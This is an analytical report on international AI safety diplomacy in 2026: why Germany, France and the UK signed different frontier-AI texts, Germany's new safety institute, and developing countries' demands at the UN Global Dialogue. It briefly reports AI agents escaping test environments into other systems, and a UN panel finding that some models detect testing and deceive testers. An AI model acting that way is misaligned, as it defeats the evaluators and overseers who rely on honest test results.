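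The split between European governments matters less in law than it might appear to a foreign diplomat, because the AI Act applies in France, Italy and Poland exactly as it does in Finland. The nineteen governments that did not endorse the call's request for testing already belong to a Union that requires it. The split matters more for the international institution that the call proposes, because the Act does not provide for one and the member states would have to negotiate and pay for it.

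In November the Commission renewed its push for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. It hoped that Democratic victories in both houses of Congress would make the US government more receptive, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Von der Leyen warned that this would take time.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the European Commission signed it for the EU. States that join must ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout its life cycle. They have to assess and reduce risks, offer remedies to people whose rights AI has violated, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

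The convention has no provisions specific to frontier models. It has no computing threshold, no list of dangerous abilities and no regulator like the AI Office. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state chooses whether to apply the convention's obligations or take other measures that serve the same purpose.

It also has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law. Research and development are exempt until a system is available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception is clearer than anything in the AI Act's research exclusion, and it could cover an agent that breaks out of a test and takes people's private data.

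According to Schwab and colleagues, African governments had no part in the negotiations, and Cameroon and Ghana did not join the drafting committee as observers until 2025, after the text was final. The convention enters into force once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Joe Biden, but signing alone does not oblige it to carry out the convention.

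## Why do Germany, France and the United Kingdom sign different texts?

In September 2026 Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, signed the Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier models, which France and the United Kingdom did not join. Seven weeks later France launched its own call in Paris, and Germany did not join. The United Kingdom, which founded the summit series, had refused to sign the Paris summit statement in 2025.

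The differences have more to do with who convenes the talks and what each government wants for its own industry, and Germany's position has changed the most. Law doesn't explain much, since the EU's AI Act applies equally in Germany and France. The three governments also don't seem to disagree much about the danger. All three accepted at Bletchley that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, and in 2026 all three argued for some kind of international oversight.

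### Germany in 2023: regulate uses and leave models alone

In November 2023, as negotiations on the AI Act neared their end, Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint paper on foundation models, the large models on which other companies build applications. (The Act now calls them general-purpose models.) Reuters, which saw the paper, reported that the three governments opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails, and a public body might check them. The EU would impose no penalties at first but could add some later if developers broke the code.

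The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people use AI, not in the technology itself. The same model can draft a birthday message or rank job applicants, and only the second use obviously needs a law. A rule on models would also burden European developers before they had much to sell, while American companies could easily afford the legal costs.

This argument is reasonable for recruitment but weak for biological weapons. A firm that builds a customer-service tool on someone else's model cannot find out whether the model would also help somebody make a pathogen, and could not retrain it if it did. Only the developer can test and retrain the model, so a law that covers only uses leaves responsibility for the most serious risks with companies that cannot reduce them.

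Industrial interests were behind the paper. In the same month Aleph Alpha, a developer in Heidelberg, announced more than $500 million in funding from a group that included Bosch, SAP and the retailer Schwarz. Mistral was a few months old, and one of its advisers, the former French digital minister Cédric O, campaigned against strict rules for models. Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted to play in the top league. But the interests of German industry as a whole were mixed. A carmaker that buys a model from an American company would rather have the supplier test it than carry all the legal duties itself.

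The three governments got about half of what they asked for. The final Act puts binding duties on model developers but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. In 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped competing with the largest American models, so Germany no longer had a company that a rule on frontier models might one day constrain. The German government also changed in May 2025, when Friedrich Merz replaced Olaf Scholz.

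### An institute with no power to enforce

On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to found an AI Safety and Security Institute. At the Seoul summit two years earlier, Germany had promised to support such bodies, but it was not a founder of the international network, where only the EU represented it.

The German government has more or less settled the institute's purpose, but not what kind of organisation it will be. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), the institute will supply the government with technical expertise, help to assess strategic risks and evaluate frontier models. It will have no regulatory powers and is meant to complement the work of the EU's AI Office and the national market authorities, which remain responsible for enforcement. The government took the British institute as one of its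 models.

For now the institute is virtual, with a "nucleus" in two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers security, and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, covers safety. A ministry spokesperson said in early August that the nucleus was already working and in contact with its French and British counterparts and the AI Office. The formal announcement came on 31 August, three weeks before Merz signed the September call.

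Interest groups have argued that the institute should be clearly separate from both of those agencies, because a developer will share more with researchers who cannot punish it. The BSI has answered that the institute will not carry out regulatory or market surveillance work. A developer might still hesitate to show an unreleased model to people who work in a regulator's offices. Pralle and colleagues discuss one remedy, a limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government. This could give the institute more freedom over pay, which matters because it has to compete with AI companies for staff. The government has not decided whether to set up such a company or where to locate the institute permanently.

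The largest open question is the institute's scope. The Security Council's decision seems to concern mainly the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. Proposals from outside the government would add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and loss of control. The digital ministry has promised a second phase with a broader remit and more capacity, but it hasn't said exactly where the limits will be. The ministry also wants the institute to evaluate the opportunities AI offers Germany and to pass security findings on to businesses and civil society.

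That last addition makes the institute easier to defend in a country worried about its economy, but it could also make the institute's advice less clear. If the same team has to report both that a model is dangerous and that German industry badly needs it, ministers will be able to quote whichever finding they prefer.

### What Berlin said before Merz signed

Anadolu Ajansı's *Almanya yapay zeka denetimine ABD ve Çin'in katılmasını istedi* reports that on 14 September, days after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, Germany's digital ministry ruled out halting work as an option for Europe. The ministry said that digital sovereignty, the ability to run essential technology without depending on foreign suppliers, requires more development and innovation. But it took the warnings seriously, saying that models that get out of their test environment and into other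 systems on their own would be an entirely new kind of threat and would call for new policy.

The ministry also said that effective international oversight had to include the United States and China, and that Germany would raise the subject in the G7. A government spokesperson also favoured a solution among the G7 countries, according to the German public radio station Deutschlandfunk (2026). But China is not a G7 member, and the United States takes over the group's presidency in 2027.

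A week later Merz signed a call that neither country had endorsed. He was one of 18 heads of state or government on the first list, according to a count by the news agency AFP in taz's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. This was not a full reversal, because the ministry had rejected a halt and the September call doesn't ask for one. The call also invites all UN members to work on a new institution, so Merz could sign it and still believe that oversight without Washington and Beijing would fail. If the ministry was right, his signature could at best start a process that other governments would have to complete.

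Germany was not among the six countries that signed the Paris Call at its launch in November, and it did not take part in the meeting, according to the French presidency's list of participants in ABC Color. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) reports that the Canadian prime minister's office said it would keep updating the list of signatories. By early December, there was no public sign that Germany had joined and no public explanation. Opposition to the content seems unlikely, because the Paris text's provisions on outside testing are less demanding for developers than those in the text Merz had already signed.

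### Frontier oversight abroad, lighter rules at home

At the German government's Digital Summit in Berlin on 2 November, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said he took the risks of AI seriously but that the biggest risk was to move too slowly and decide nothing. He warned that Germany would then become even more dependent on others and miss its chance of growth (Deutschlandfunk, 2026). He wanted successful German and European AI companies with their own technology.

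Merz spoke in similar terms, promising to quadruple Germany's computing capacity by 2030 and to use the EU's digital omnibus to ease the burden on small and medium-sized companies. According to Presse Augsburg, he also called safety and trust a considerable advantage for Germany as a business location and gave that as the reason for founding the institute.

Six weeks earlier the same chancellor had asked for mandatory testing. Much of the apparent contradiction disappears because the two policies affect different companies. Suppose a machine-tool maker near Stuttgart buys access to an American model to plan its production. Under the September call, the American developer would have to test the model before release. Under the omnibus, the Stuttgart firm has fewer or later duties. The firm benefits from both policies because its supplier does more of the safety work and it does less. Germany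 has many such firms and no frontier developer, so a government could easily support both policies out of self-interest.

This nearly reverses the position in the 2023 paper, which would have regulated the uses of AI and left the models to self-regulation. The change was probably easier because Germany no longer had a contender. The break-ins of summer 2026 probably helped too, since they happened while the models were still in testing and so were hard to describe as problems with how AI was used.

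Still, the two policies could conflict. Wildberger wants European companies to build their own advanced models, but mandatory testing would apply to them too. Testing takes time, and he has named slowness as the biggest risk. Germany's conduct in 2023, when it had a candidate for such a company, suggests that its support for strict rules might weaken if European developers succeed. Much would depend on whether the government meant it when it called safety a competitive advantage. Christoph Neuberger, director of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, shares that view, and told Deutschlandfunk that a balanced legal framework could work in Europe's favour and be a model for other countries.

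Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, said that politicians were losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He thought the EU and the American government could act at once by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. The threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour, he said in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX.

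Spielkamp is right that Europe does not need a new treaty before it can fine a developer. But the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so Merz can only press it to act. Lawyers also still dispute whether the AI Act covers a model in testing. Criminal law may not fill the gap, since hacking offences generally require intent and an agent may have broken in without anyone intending it to. Spielkamp's point still sets a fair test for the German government, which could back tough enforcement in Brussels to show that it means what it signed.

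### France: investment first, then a call of its own

France sided with Germany in 2023 and still has the same reason to do so. Mistral remains the leading European developer of general-purpose models, and President Emmanuel Macron regularly presents it as proof that France can compete. When France hosted the 2025 summit, it shifted the emphasis from severe risk to investment. Companies such as SAP, Amazon's cloud business and Spotify used the event to argue for wider use of AI, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan there to mobilise €200 billion for European AI.

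In his closing speech at that summit, Macron spoke of a "need for rules" and a framework of trust so that AI could advance, as reported in PressAfrik's *déclaration commune de 61 États sur la nécessité d'une IA «éthique»*. He saw these rules as a means of getting people to use AI.

Macron's industrial policy continued on the same lines. In a November 2025 speech, he asked for simpler regulation, heavy investment and stronger protection of the European market against American and Chinese technology companies (News, *Macron calls for 'massive' acceleration of AI adoption in France, Europe*, 2025). He also announced a letter of intent between France, Germany, Mistral and the German software company SAP.

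France gave no official reason for not signing the September 2026 call. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* called France's absence particularly visible, given how many European partners had signed, and noted that the minister responsible for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented. It also warned against treating a missing signature as opposition. France is not known to have signed since.

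French officials' public statements that week were close to the call. At the Security Council meeting that France had convened, the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said he wanted to strengthen guardrails without delay and organise a world governance of AI, ChannelNews reported. The site guessed that France would rather launch a text than join one, and the Paris Call in November fits that guess. But France could have signed the earlier call and still launched its own, and Finland and Norway signed both.

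France has kept its industrial policy alongside the Paris Call. On 2 December 2026 Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, brought European leaders together with Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens, and the companies committed to joint AI projects. The French presidency estimated that the projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to the European economy in the first half of the 2030s, according to the Greek news site Enikos (2026). On 1 December Macron said that AI would not spread widely without trust, much as he had in 2025. In 2026, however, he added loss of control and weapons to the things people need to trust governments to handle.

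France and Germany now hold similar positions. Both want European models, simpler rules for companies and some international control of frontier AI, and they work together on the first two. Disagreement over policy doesn't explain why they sign different texts.

### The United Kingdom: founder and frequent absentee

Britain said it refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025 because the text was unclear on global governance and contained too little on national security. The next day the minister Alex Norris denied on television that the government had sided with the Trump administration. "We make decisions based on what's best for the British people," he said, as quoted in The Independent's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’*. The government also said it would keep working with France on other initiatives. CSIS accepts that London and Washington had very different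 reasons for not signing.

Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, faced the same question in September 2026. He did not criticise the Norwegian and Finnish call. He told the UN General Assembly that Britain would act as an "honest broker" and use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a single set of global principles and standards. He said this would bring together welcome initiatives from others, including Norway's. Hughes adds in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that British officials had threatened developers with legislation unless they gave full visibility of new models. Hours before Burnham spoke, Trump had told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme of control.

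The best-known interpretation comes from Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister in Burnham's party. He pointed out that Britain has special access to American models through its AI Security Institute, which was partly why the government would want to stay aligned with Washington. He did not think this was a good enough reason not to sign, and in Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* he urged Burnham to sign and then broker an agreement with the United States on mandatory testing. Before his first meeting with Trump, Burnham said he wanted to assure the president that Britain would look for a "sweet spot" between holding AI back and releasing models without safeguards.

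Within days it became harder to argue that caution was working. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the Trump administration asked the two companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them. The stated aim was to make sure the models were secure before they were shared with partners. British officials played down the effect. Jones may still be right about the motive, because a government can hold back to get access and then fail to get it. If anything, the request gave London a new reason not to annoy Washington further.

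Britain has kept cooperating with the countries whose call it didn't sign. In October it renewed a security partnership with Canada that includes shared work on standards and possibly coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). On 12 November British and Norwegian ministers agreed to look for ways their countries' initiatives could reinforce each other. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* creates no legal obligations, but it makes a strong British objection to Norway's proposal seem unlikely. In *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), Chatham House called Britain "noticeably absent" from the September call and thought it could still lead by coordinating the others.

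At the start of December, Burnham named his G20 plan the Manchester Compact and gave it four guardrails. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists them: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and the public can be confident AI is a force for good. The British institute was to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 met in Miami. Burnham also said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

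The second and third guardrails are very close to what Norway and Finland had asked for. The September call goes further by proposing mandatory testing and an international institution. The Compact is distinctive for its forum, the G20, which includes both the United States and China.

Burnham's government has also explained why it thinks it needs other countries. When critics proposed an emergency power to switch off runaway AI, a spokesperson replied that blocking a model in Britain would not stop anyone from developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. That is a fair objection to relying on a national switch, though a country under attack might still want one. It is also a strong reason to join every serious international effort, including the two that Britain had not joined.

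### Who signed what

Italy and the Netherlands are useful for comparison because Italy co-wrote the 2023 paper and the Netherlands signed both calls in 2026. The last two rows show the position at launch.

| Text | Germany | France | United Kingdom | Italy | Netherlands | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
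| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes (Commission president) | No |
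| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | Yes | Probably not | No | Yes | No | No |

Britain may have signed the Paris Call, but only the Dutch government's copy lists it as a signatory. Libnanews reports that Burnham joined the meeting remotely and offered the British institute's expertise.

### Industry, Washington or the wish to lead

The influence of domestic industry explains the 2023 paper on binding law well, but it explains the signing of voluntary statements much less well. It should lead governments with a national developer to avoid texts that put duties on developers, yet Canada, which has Cohere, signed both calls in 2026. Mistral itself signed the Paris Call. So did Black Forest Labs from Freiburg, Domyn from Milan and Synthesia from London, although the German and Italian governments did not sign and the British government probably did not. A company that finds a voluntary text harmless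 is unlikely to lobby its government against it.

Dependence on Washington looks like a much better explanation for Britain. If Britain didn't sign the Paris Call, its record matches the American one in every row of the table, and no other European country comes as close. But the table covers only seven texts, and nearly everyone supported four of them, so the match depends on three refusals. Britain gave a different reason from Washington's for one of these, and all three could also reflect a simple British preference for its own forum.

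Dependence also can't fully explain the difference, because Germany and Canada rely on American models and cloud services too. Britain has something more specific to lose, which is its access to models before their release. In April 2026, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, announced that Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, and added that this should not be seen as weakening the relationship with the United States (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). German ministers draw nearly the opposite conclusion, citing the same dependence as a reason to build their own technology.

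The explanation that countries hold back because they want to lead their own initiatives fits France best. France signed the British, Korean and Indian summit texts, so it has no general objection to other people's drafts. But those summits had an agreed host, whereas the September call came without warning, two days before France's own Security Council meeting. France may not have wanted to arrive there as a late supporter of somebody else's plan. Burnham's G20 plan gives Britain a similar motive. Germany had no rival text to promote in September, and it signed. The explanation fails for Canada, however, because Mark Carney proposed a body of his own and still signed both calls. It also does not explain why Germany did not sign in November, though Merz may not have been at the meeting where leaders signed.

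Britain's dependence on the United States and its own ambitions have so far led it to the same policy, so it is hard to tell which explains its choices. That could become clearer at the G20 in 2027. If Trump still rejects global rules, Burnham will have to choose between a compact mild enough for Washington to accept and a stronger one published outside the G20 with whoever is willing to sign.

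## What do middle-income countries want from AI safety diplomacy?

Before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the United Nations spent six months asking governments, companies, researchers and campaigners what the meeting should cover, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. This is probably because most UN members are middle-income countries or poorer.

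In their speeches, some poorer countries emphasize development and others emphasize safety. In the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the Dialogue's opening plenary, Cambodia's minister says that governance should enable AI's potential and not constrain it. Eswatini's prime minister says that voluntary principles are not enough, and that AI systems must not set their own path of growth outside human authority. Norway and Finland published something quite similar to Eswatini's position two months later.

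### Four demands that tend to merge

India, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Indonesia all belong to the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that negotiate together at the UN. The bloc regards AI as "first and foremost a development issue". In Geneva, Uruguay asked on its behalf for permanent capacity-building, new voluntary financing, a Dialogue that leads to practical work, and better coordination among UN bodies. Frontier models are not on that list, although the bloc also wants every country to take part in developing, deploying and governing AI.

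"Capacity" and "inclusion" can each mean at least four different things, and getting one of them may not help a government get the others.

| Demand | What a government would get | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models and computing | Chips, data centres, and models it can run and adapt | Companies, and the states that control exports |
| Training and institutions | Regulators, researchers and officials who can judge an AI system | Mainly the country itself, with outside money |
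| Protection from present harms | Action against fraud, abusive images and biased systems | Its own legislators, and the companies that run the services |
| A vote on rules for frontier models | A say in when developers must test, report or hold back | The states where the developers are based |

Access to AI and a role in safety negotiations meet different needs. If a country received ten thousand chips and a free model, its health ministry could build an assistant that speaks the local language. But the government still couldn't tell whether a new American model makes it easier to break into the central bank, and nobody would have to warn it. Joining negotiations on capability thresholds might get it that warning, but wouldn't help the ministry provide health care.

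Countries demand access to computing because it is so concentrated. More than 150 countries have none of the large data centres that AI work relies on, while India has at least five, according to figures from the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). Libya's leader told the plenary that Africa, with 1.4 billion people, has less than 2% of the world's data centres.

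Lesotho's deputy prime minister said that without skilled people and working institutions, a country can neither regulate AI nor help write global rules. She did not think access was the central problem for small states. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, had made a similar point in New Delhi in February, at a session covered in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He said standards that are strong on paper have no effect unless an agency can enforce them.

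The UN already does a lot of capacity-building, but not much of it is training. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* gives a count of 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies, with only 87 initiatives involving more than one body. The UN's wider catalogue of AI work consists mostly of AI tools and research products, with about 500 entries for each, compared with 152 for training and the reporting of results.

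The vote on frontier rules is the hardest of the four to get. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) considers giving future summits a smaller track for countries with advanced AI abilities. It acknowledges that there is no obvious way to decide which countries qualify, and suggests geographical diversity as one criterion. Such a track might produce more specific agreements on frontier models, but it would probably exclude most middle-income countries.

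### What seven governments have said or signed

**India** has put the most diplomatic effort into the subject. Informatics' *International eGov Update October 2025* (2025) reports that when the UN launched the Dialogue in New York in September 2025, the top official at India's technology ministry asked for a collaborative global framework with meaningful participation from the Global South. India pursued the same aim when it hosted the AI summit in New Delhi, where its declaration on spreading the technology drew more endorsers than any other AI summit's. It also wanted investment. India has its own developers, a very large market and several computing hubs, so it can expect to gain more than most countries from wider access.

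At the same summit, Brazil was among the more cautious speakers. Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* groups it with Serbia and Estonia, whose speakers raised digital domination, ethical dilemmas and the need for robust governance. Brazil's domestic plans cover most of the four demands. Okolo and Raji's *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes how Brazil's AI bill would require a risk assessment before a system goes into use and penalize violations. Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

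South Africa set up an AI initiative during its 2025 G20 presidency. The country's clearest statement about frontier models is its signature on the September 2026 call.

Kenya has been more involved in AI safety diplomacy than any other African country. It helped found the international network of AI safety institutes, and France included it in the G7's discussions at Evian in June 2026, along with India, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea. In Geneva its envoy, Philip Thigo, asked for a say in decisions more than for equipment, saying that countries in the Global South needed to step up and make sure that everyone was at the table (G20 Interfaith Forum, 2026).

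Indonesia's position is clearest in texts it has adopted with other countries. In 2024 it signed the Seoul ministerial statement on severe risks. That year, it and the other members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, also issued a guide that sorts AI systems into three levels of risk and recommends human control at the highest level. The guide is voluntary and written mainly for companies.

Kazakhstan seems to want good relations with every camp. Its AI minister told the Geneva plenary about a planned data-centre complex of at least one gigawatt and a new AI law, and said that countries' basic approaches to safety and accountability should be compatible. Kazakhstan joined an American technology partnership in June and signed the Norwegian and Finnish call in September. Türkiye has been more selective. It signed at Bletchley in 2023, the Seoul ministerial statement in 2024 and the call of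 September 2026, but it is not among the signatories on the first Paris list or at New Delhi. These choices suggest a preference for texts about severe risk, though three signatures are weak evidence.

### Can safety language keep technology from poorer countries?

Many of these governments suspect that rules about dangerous models will end up restricting who can have good ones. Two countries hold nearly all the frontier models and most of the chips. If the world agrees that such models are hazardous, those two countries will have a respectable reason to withhold them, and latecomers will have to pay for tests and licences that the leaders didn't need at the same stage.

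Zambia told the Geneva plenary, on behalf of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, that all countries have an equal right to design, develop and use AI. China uses the group as a main channel for its AI diplomacy. The group also urged states not to apply unilateral economic measures that break international law, which is the usual UN phrase for sanctions and, by extension, export controls. Okolo and Raji go further and describe poorer countries' dependence on foreign AI as a contemporary form of technological colonialism.

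Indian diplomats probably have the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in mind as a precedent for international AI rules. The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids all others to get them. India never joined it and has always called it discriminatory. Norway's prime minister compared his proposed AI institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check compliance with the treaty. India belongs to the agency but probably found the comparison less attractive than Norway did.

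The suspicion gained a concrete example in June 2026, when an American export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants said that many countries joining American technology partnerships now wanted reassurance that they would keep their access. The American delegate in New Delhi had used the same argument, complaining that talk of safety shut out developing countries. This is odd, given that his own government controls more of the world's access to AI than any safety institute does.

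The argument is much stronger against some safety rules than others. Limiting the release of powerful open models, which anyone can download and run, could deprive Kenyan firms of the cheapest tools they have. The UN's scientific panel described open models as an opportunity for developing countries, though not a complete solution. But a law that makes OpenAI show an unreleased model to outside testers would do Kenya no harm, except perhaps to delay access by a few weeks. Because both count as "safety" rules, a diplomat who distrusts the first can end up voting against the second.

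The reply to this suspicion is that poorer countries would also suffer from severe misuse and have less protection against it. The panel's working group on security told the plenary that these risks fall disproportionately on the Global South, which relies heavily on foreign software and has little capacity to limit the damage. Models' behavior is also harder to predict there, because developers have less local data to test them on. The panel found that 38 countries recorded cases of AI being used to impersonate public officials in 2024, but that only a few wealthy countries and institutions were able to respond.

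Sangbu Kim of the World Bank said in New Delhi that AI can help attackers get through almost any existing defence, but that defenders can also use it to build stronger ones. He wanted poorer countries to work with large technology firms on mock attacks and to design safety into systems before using them widely.

This reply seems right about hacking, since an attacker can reach a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in Hamburg. But that risk supports the demand for training and institutions at least as much as it supports rules on developers, because a country warned about a dangerous model needs somebody who can understand the warning and patch the systems in time. Governments worried about frontier risk therefore have a selfish reason to pay for capacity-building, though the United Nations transcript suggests few of them have done so on any scale. In it, Secretary-General António Guterres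 said that private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, and that public money for AI capacity in developing countries was a rounding error by comparison.

### How the UN built its panel

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States drafted the first, on safe and trustworthy systems, and China drafted the second, on capacity-building. That September, in the Global Digital Compact, member states agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue. The Assembly set up both by consensus on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

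The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions, chosen after a search that covered 140 countries. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. Guterres proposed the members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. Researchers from Egypt, Chile, India, Nigeria and China were among those who presented its findings. Ressa told the plenary that people from the AI industry also sit on the panel.

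The panel wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks, in seven working groups. Several of its findings bear on frontier models:

- The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.
- The length of software task that AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, and reliable methods of control are not keeping up.
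- Some advanced models can detect that they are being tested and deceive the testers.
- Checks on safety still depend largely on what developers choose to reveal.

Other findings matter more to a health or education minister. Current AI works well in only a handful of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, although at least 1,000 more already have the basis for it. People have used AI to manipulate images of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries. AI raises productivity on some tasks, but the gains don't spread through an economy unless firms have the data, skills and organisation to use the tools. The panel admitted that most of its evidence on jobs and growth came from rich countries, large companies and English speakers.

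The panel also argued that it may be too late to act on a risk by the time the evidence is clear. But its chairs declined to recommend any policy because they thought that would politicise the evidence. This was probably wise for a body that serves both Washington and Beijing, though it leaves a small foreign ministry with a list of risks and no advice on which to tackle first.

In August the panel was expected to follow up with shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. The first brief, published on 21 September, was instead about loss of human control. Nobody has explained the change. An obvious possible explanation is the summer's break-ins by AI agents, which may have moved the panel closer to the concerns of the safety institutes.

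### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations. The over 3,000 participants included more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

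The Assembly designed the Dialogue so that it could not negotiate anything. Camelli and de Mooij note that the Dialogue also received no new money from the UN's regular budget and relies on voluntary contributions. Their paper, which Norway funded, proposed using the first two meetings to prepare a common roadmap, including a shared method for evaluating frontier models. They warned in January against two days of scripted national statements.

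Delegates spent much of the meeting on scripted national statements. They also discussed four themes: AI's opportunities, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight. In the plenary, the microphones switched off after five minutes for heads of government and speakers for groups, and after three for ministers. The Uruguayan representative, speaking for most of the developing world, ran out of time during her fourth point.

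At the opening, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to check them. He also proposed a pledge on child safety, with independent oversight of any system children can use. He promised recommendations on a global fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing, and said more than 20 states had nominated training centres for a new UN network. The Group of 77 itself asks only for voluntary financing, so the size of such a fund would depend on donors.

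Some delegations asked for binding rules. Luxembourg's prime minister said that states should be ready to establish them wherever voluntary principles fall short, and Algeria said that principles without mechanisms or measurable progress had little effect. Georgia's president spoke of preventing existential risks. These speeches suggest that concern about severe risk extends beyond rich countries with technology industries.

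The official outcome was a summary by the co-chairs. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the need to close divides in computing and skills, the protection of human rights, particularly children's, and the need for international cooperation. None of these areas is specifically about frontier models, and none includes a prohibition. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, campaigners had asked for the summary to include prohibitions, among them one on AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

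Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Some experts Tanner and colleagues heard from saw it as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. Chatham House thinks the process cannot bind the United States or China but can help other countries make their rules compatible. It highlights Costa Rica's proposal for a minimum set of common tools by 2027, such as shared terms, comparable risk categories, incident reports that other countries can use, and tests in several languages. The proposal is modest, but it would serve two of the four demands, since a small regulator could use another country's test results instead of producing its own.

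The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. It is the last one the current mandate provides for, so the panel's first full term will outlast the forum it reports to unless the Assembly renews the Dialogue.

### What China and the United States have offered

In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, India, South Africa, Indonesia and China, issued a joint statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro. They wanted the United Nations at the centre, respect for each state's right to make its own rules, and capacity-building for developing countries. The Group of 77 said much the same in Geneva a year later.

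In the same month, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with a likely headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement there in July 2026. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' account said few of the signatories had sent senior figures. Large emerging economies were prominent among the signatories, but few African countries and no Western ones took part.

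China presents the organisation as a partner that will help members build their own AI industries, not an exclusive club. At the signing conference, China's planning ministry published an action plan covering eight areas, including computing, open systems and security. The experts saw few firm commitments and thought the signing was more about appearances. They thought China had so far done more for poorer countries by releasing open models than through diplomacy. In Geneva, China's industry minister also credited DeepSeek and other Chinese models with lowering the cost of using AI.

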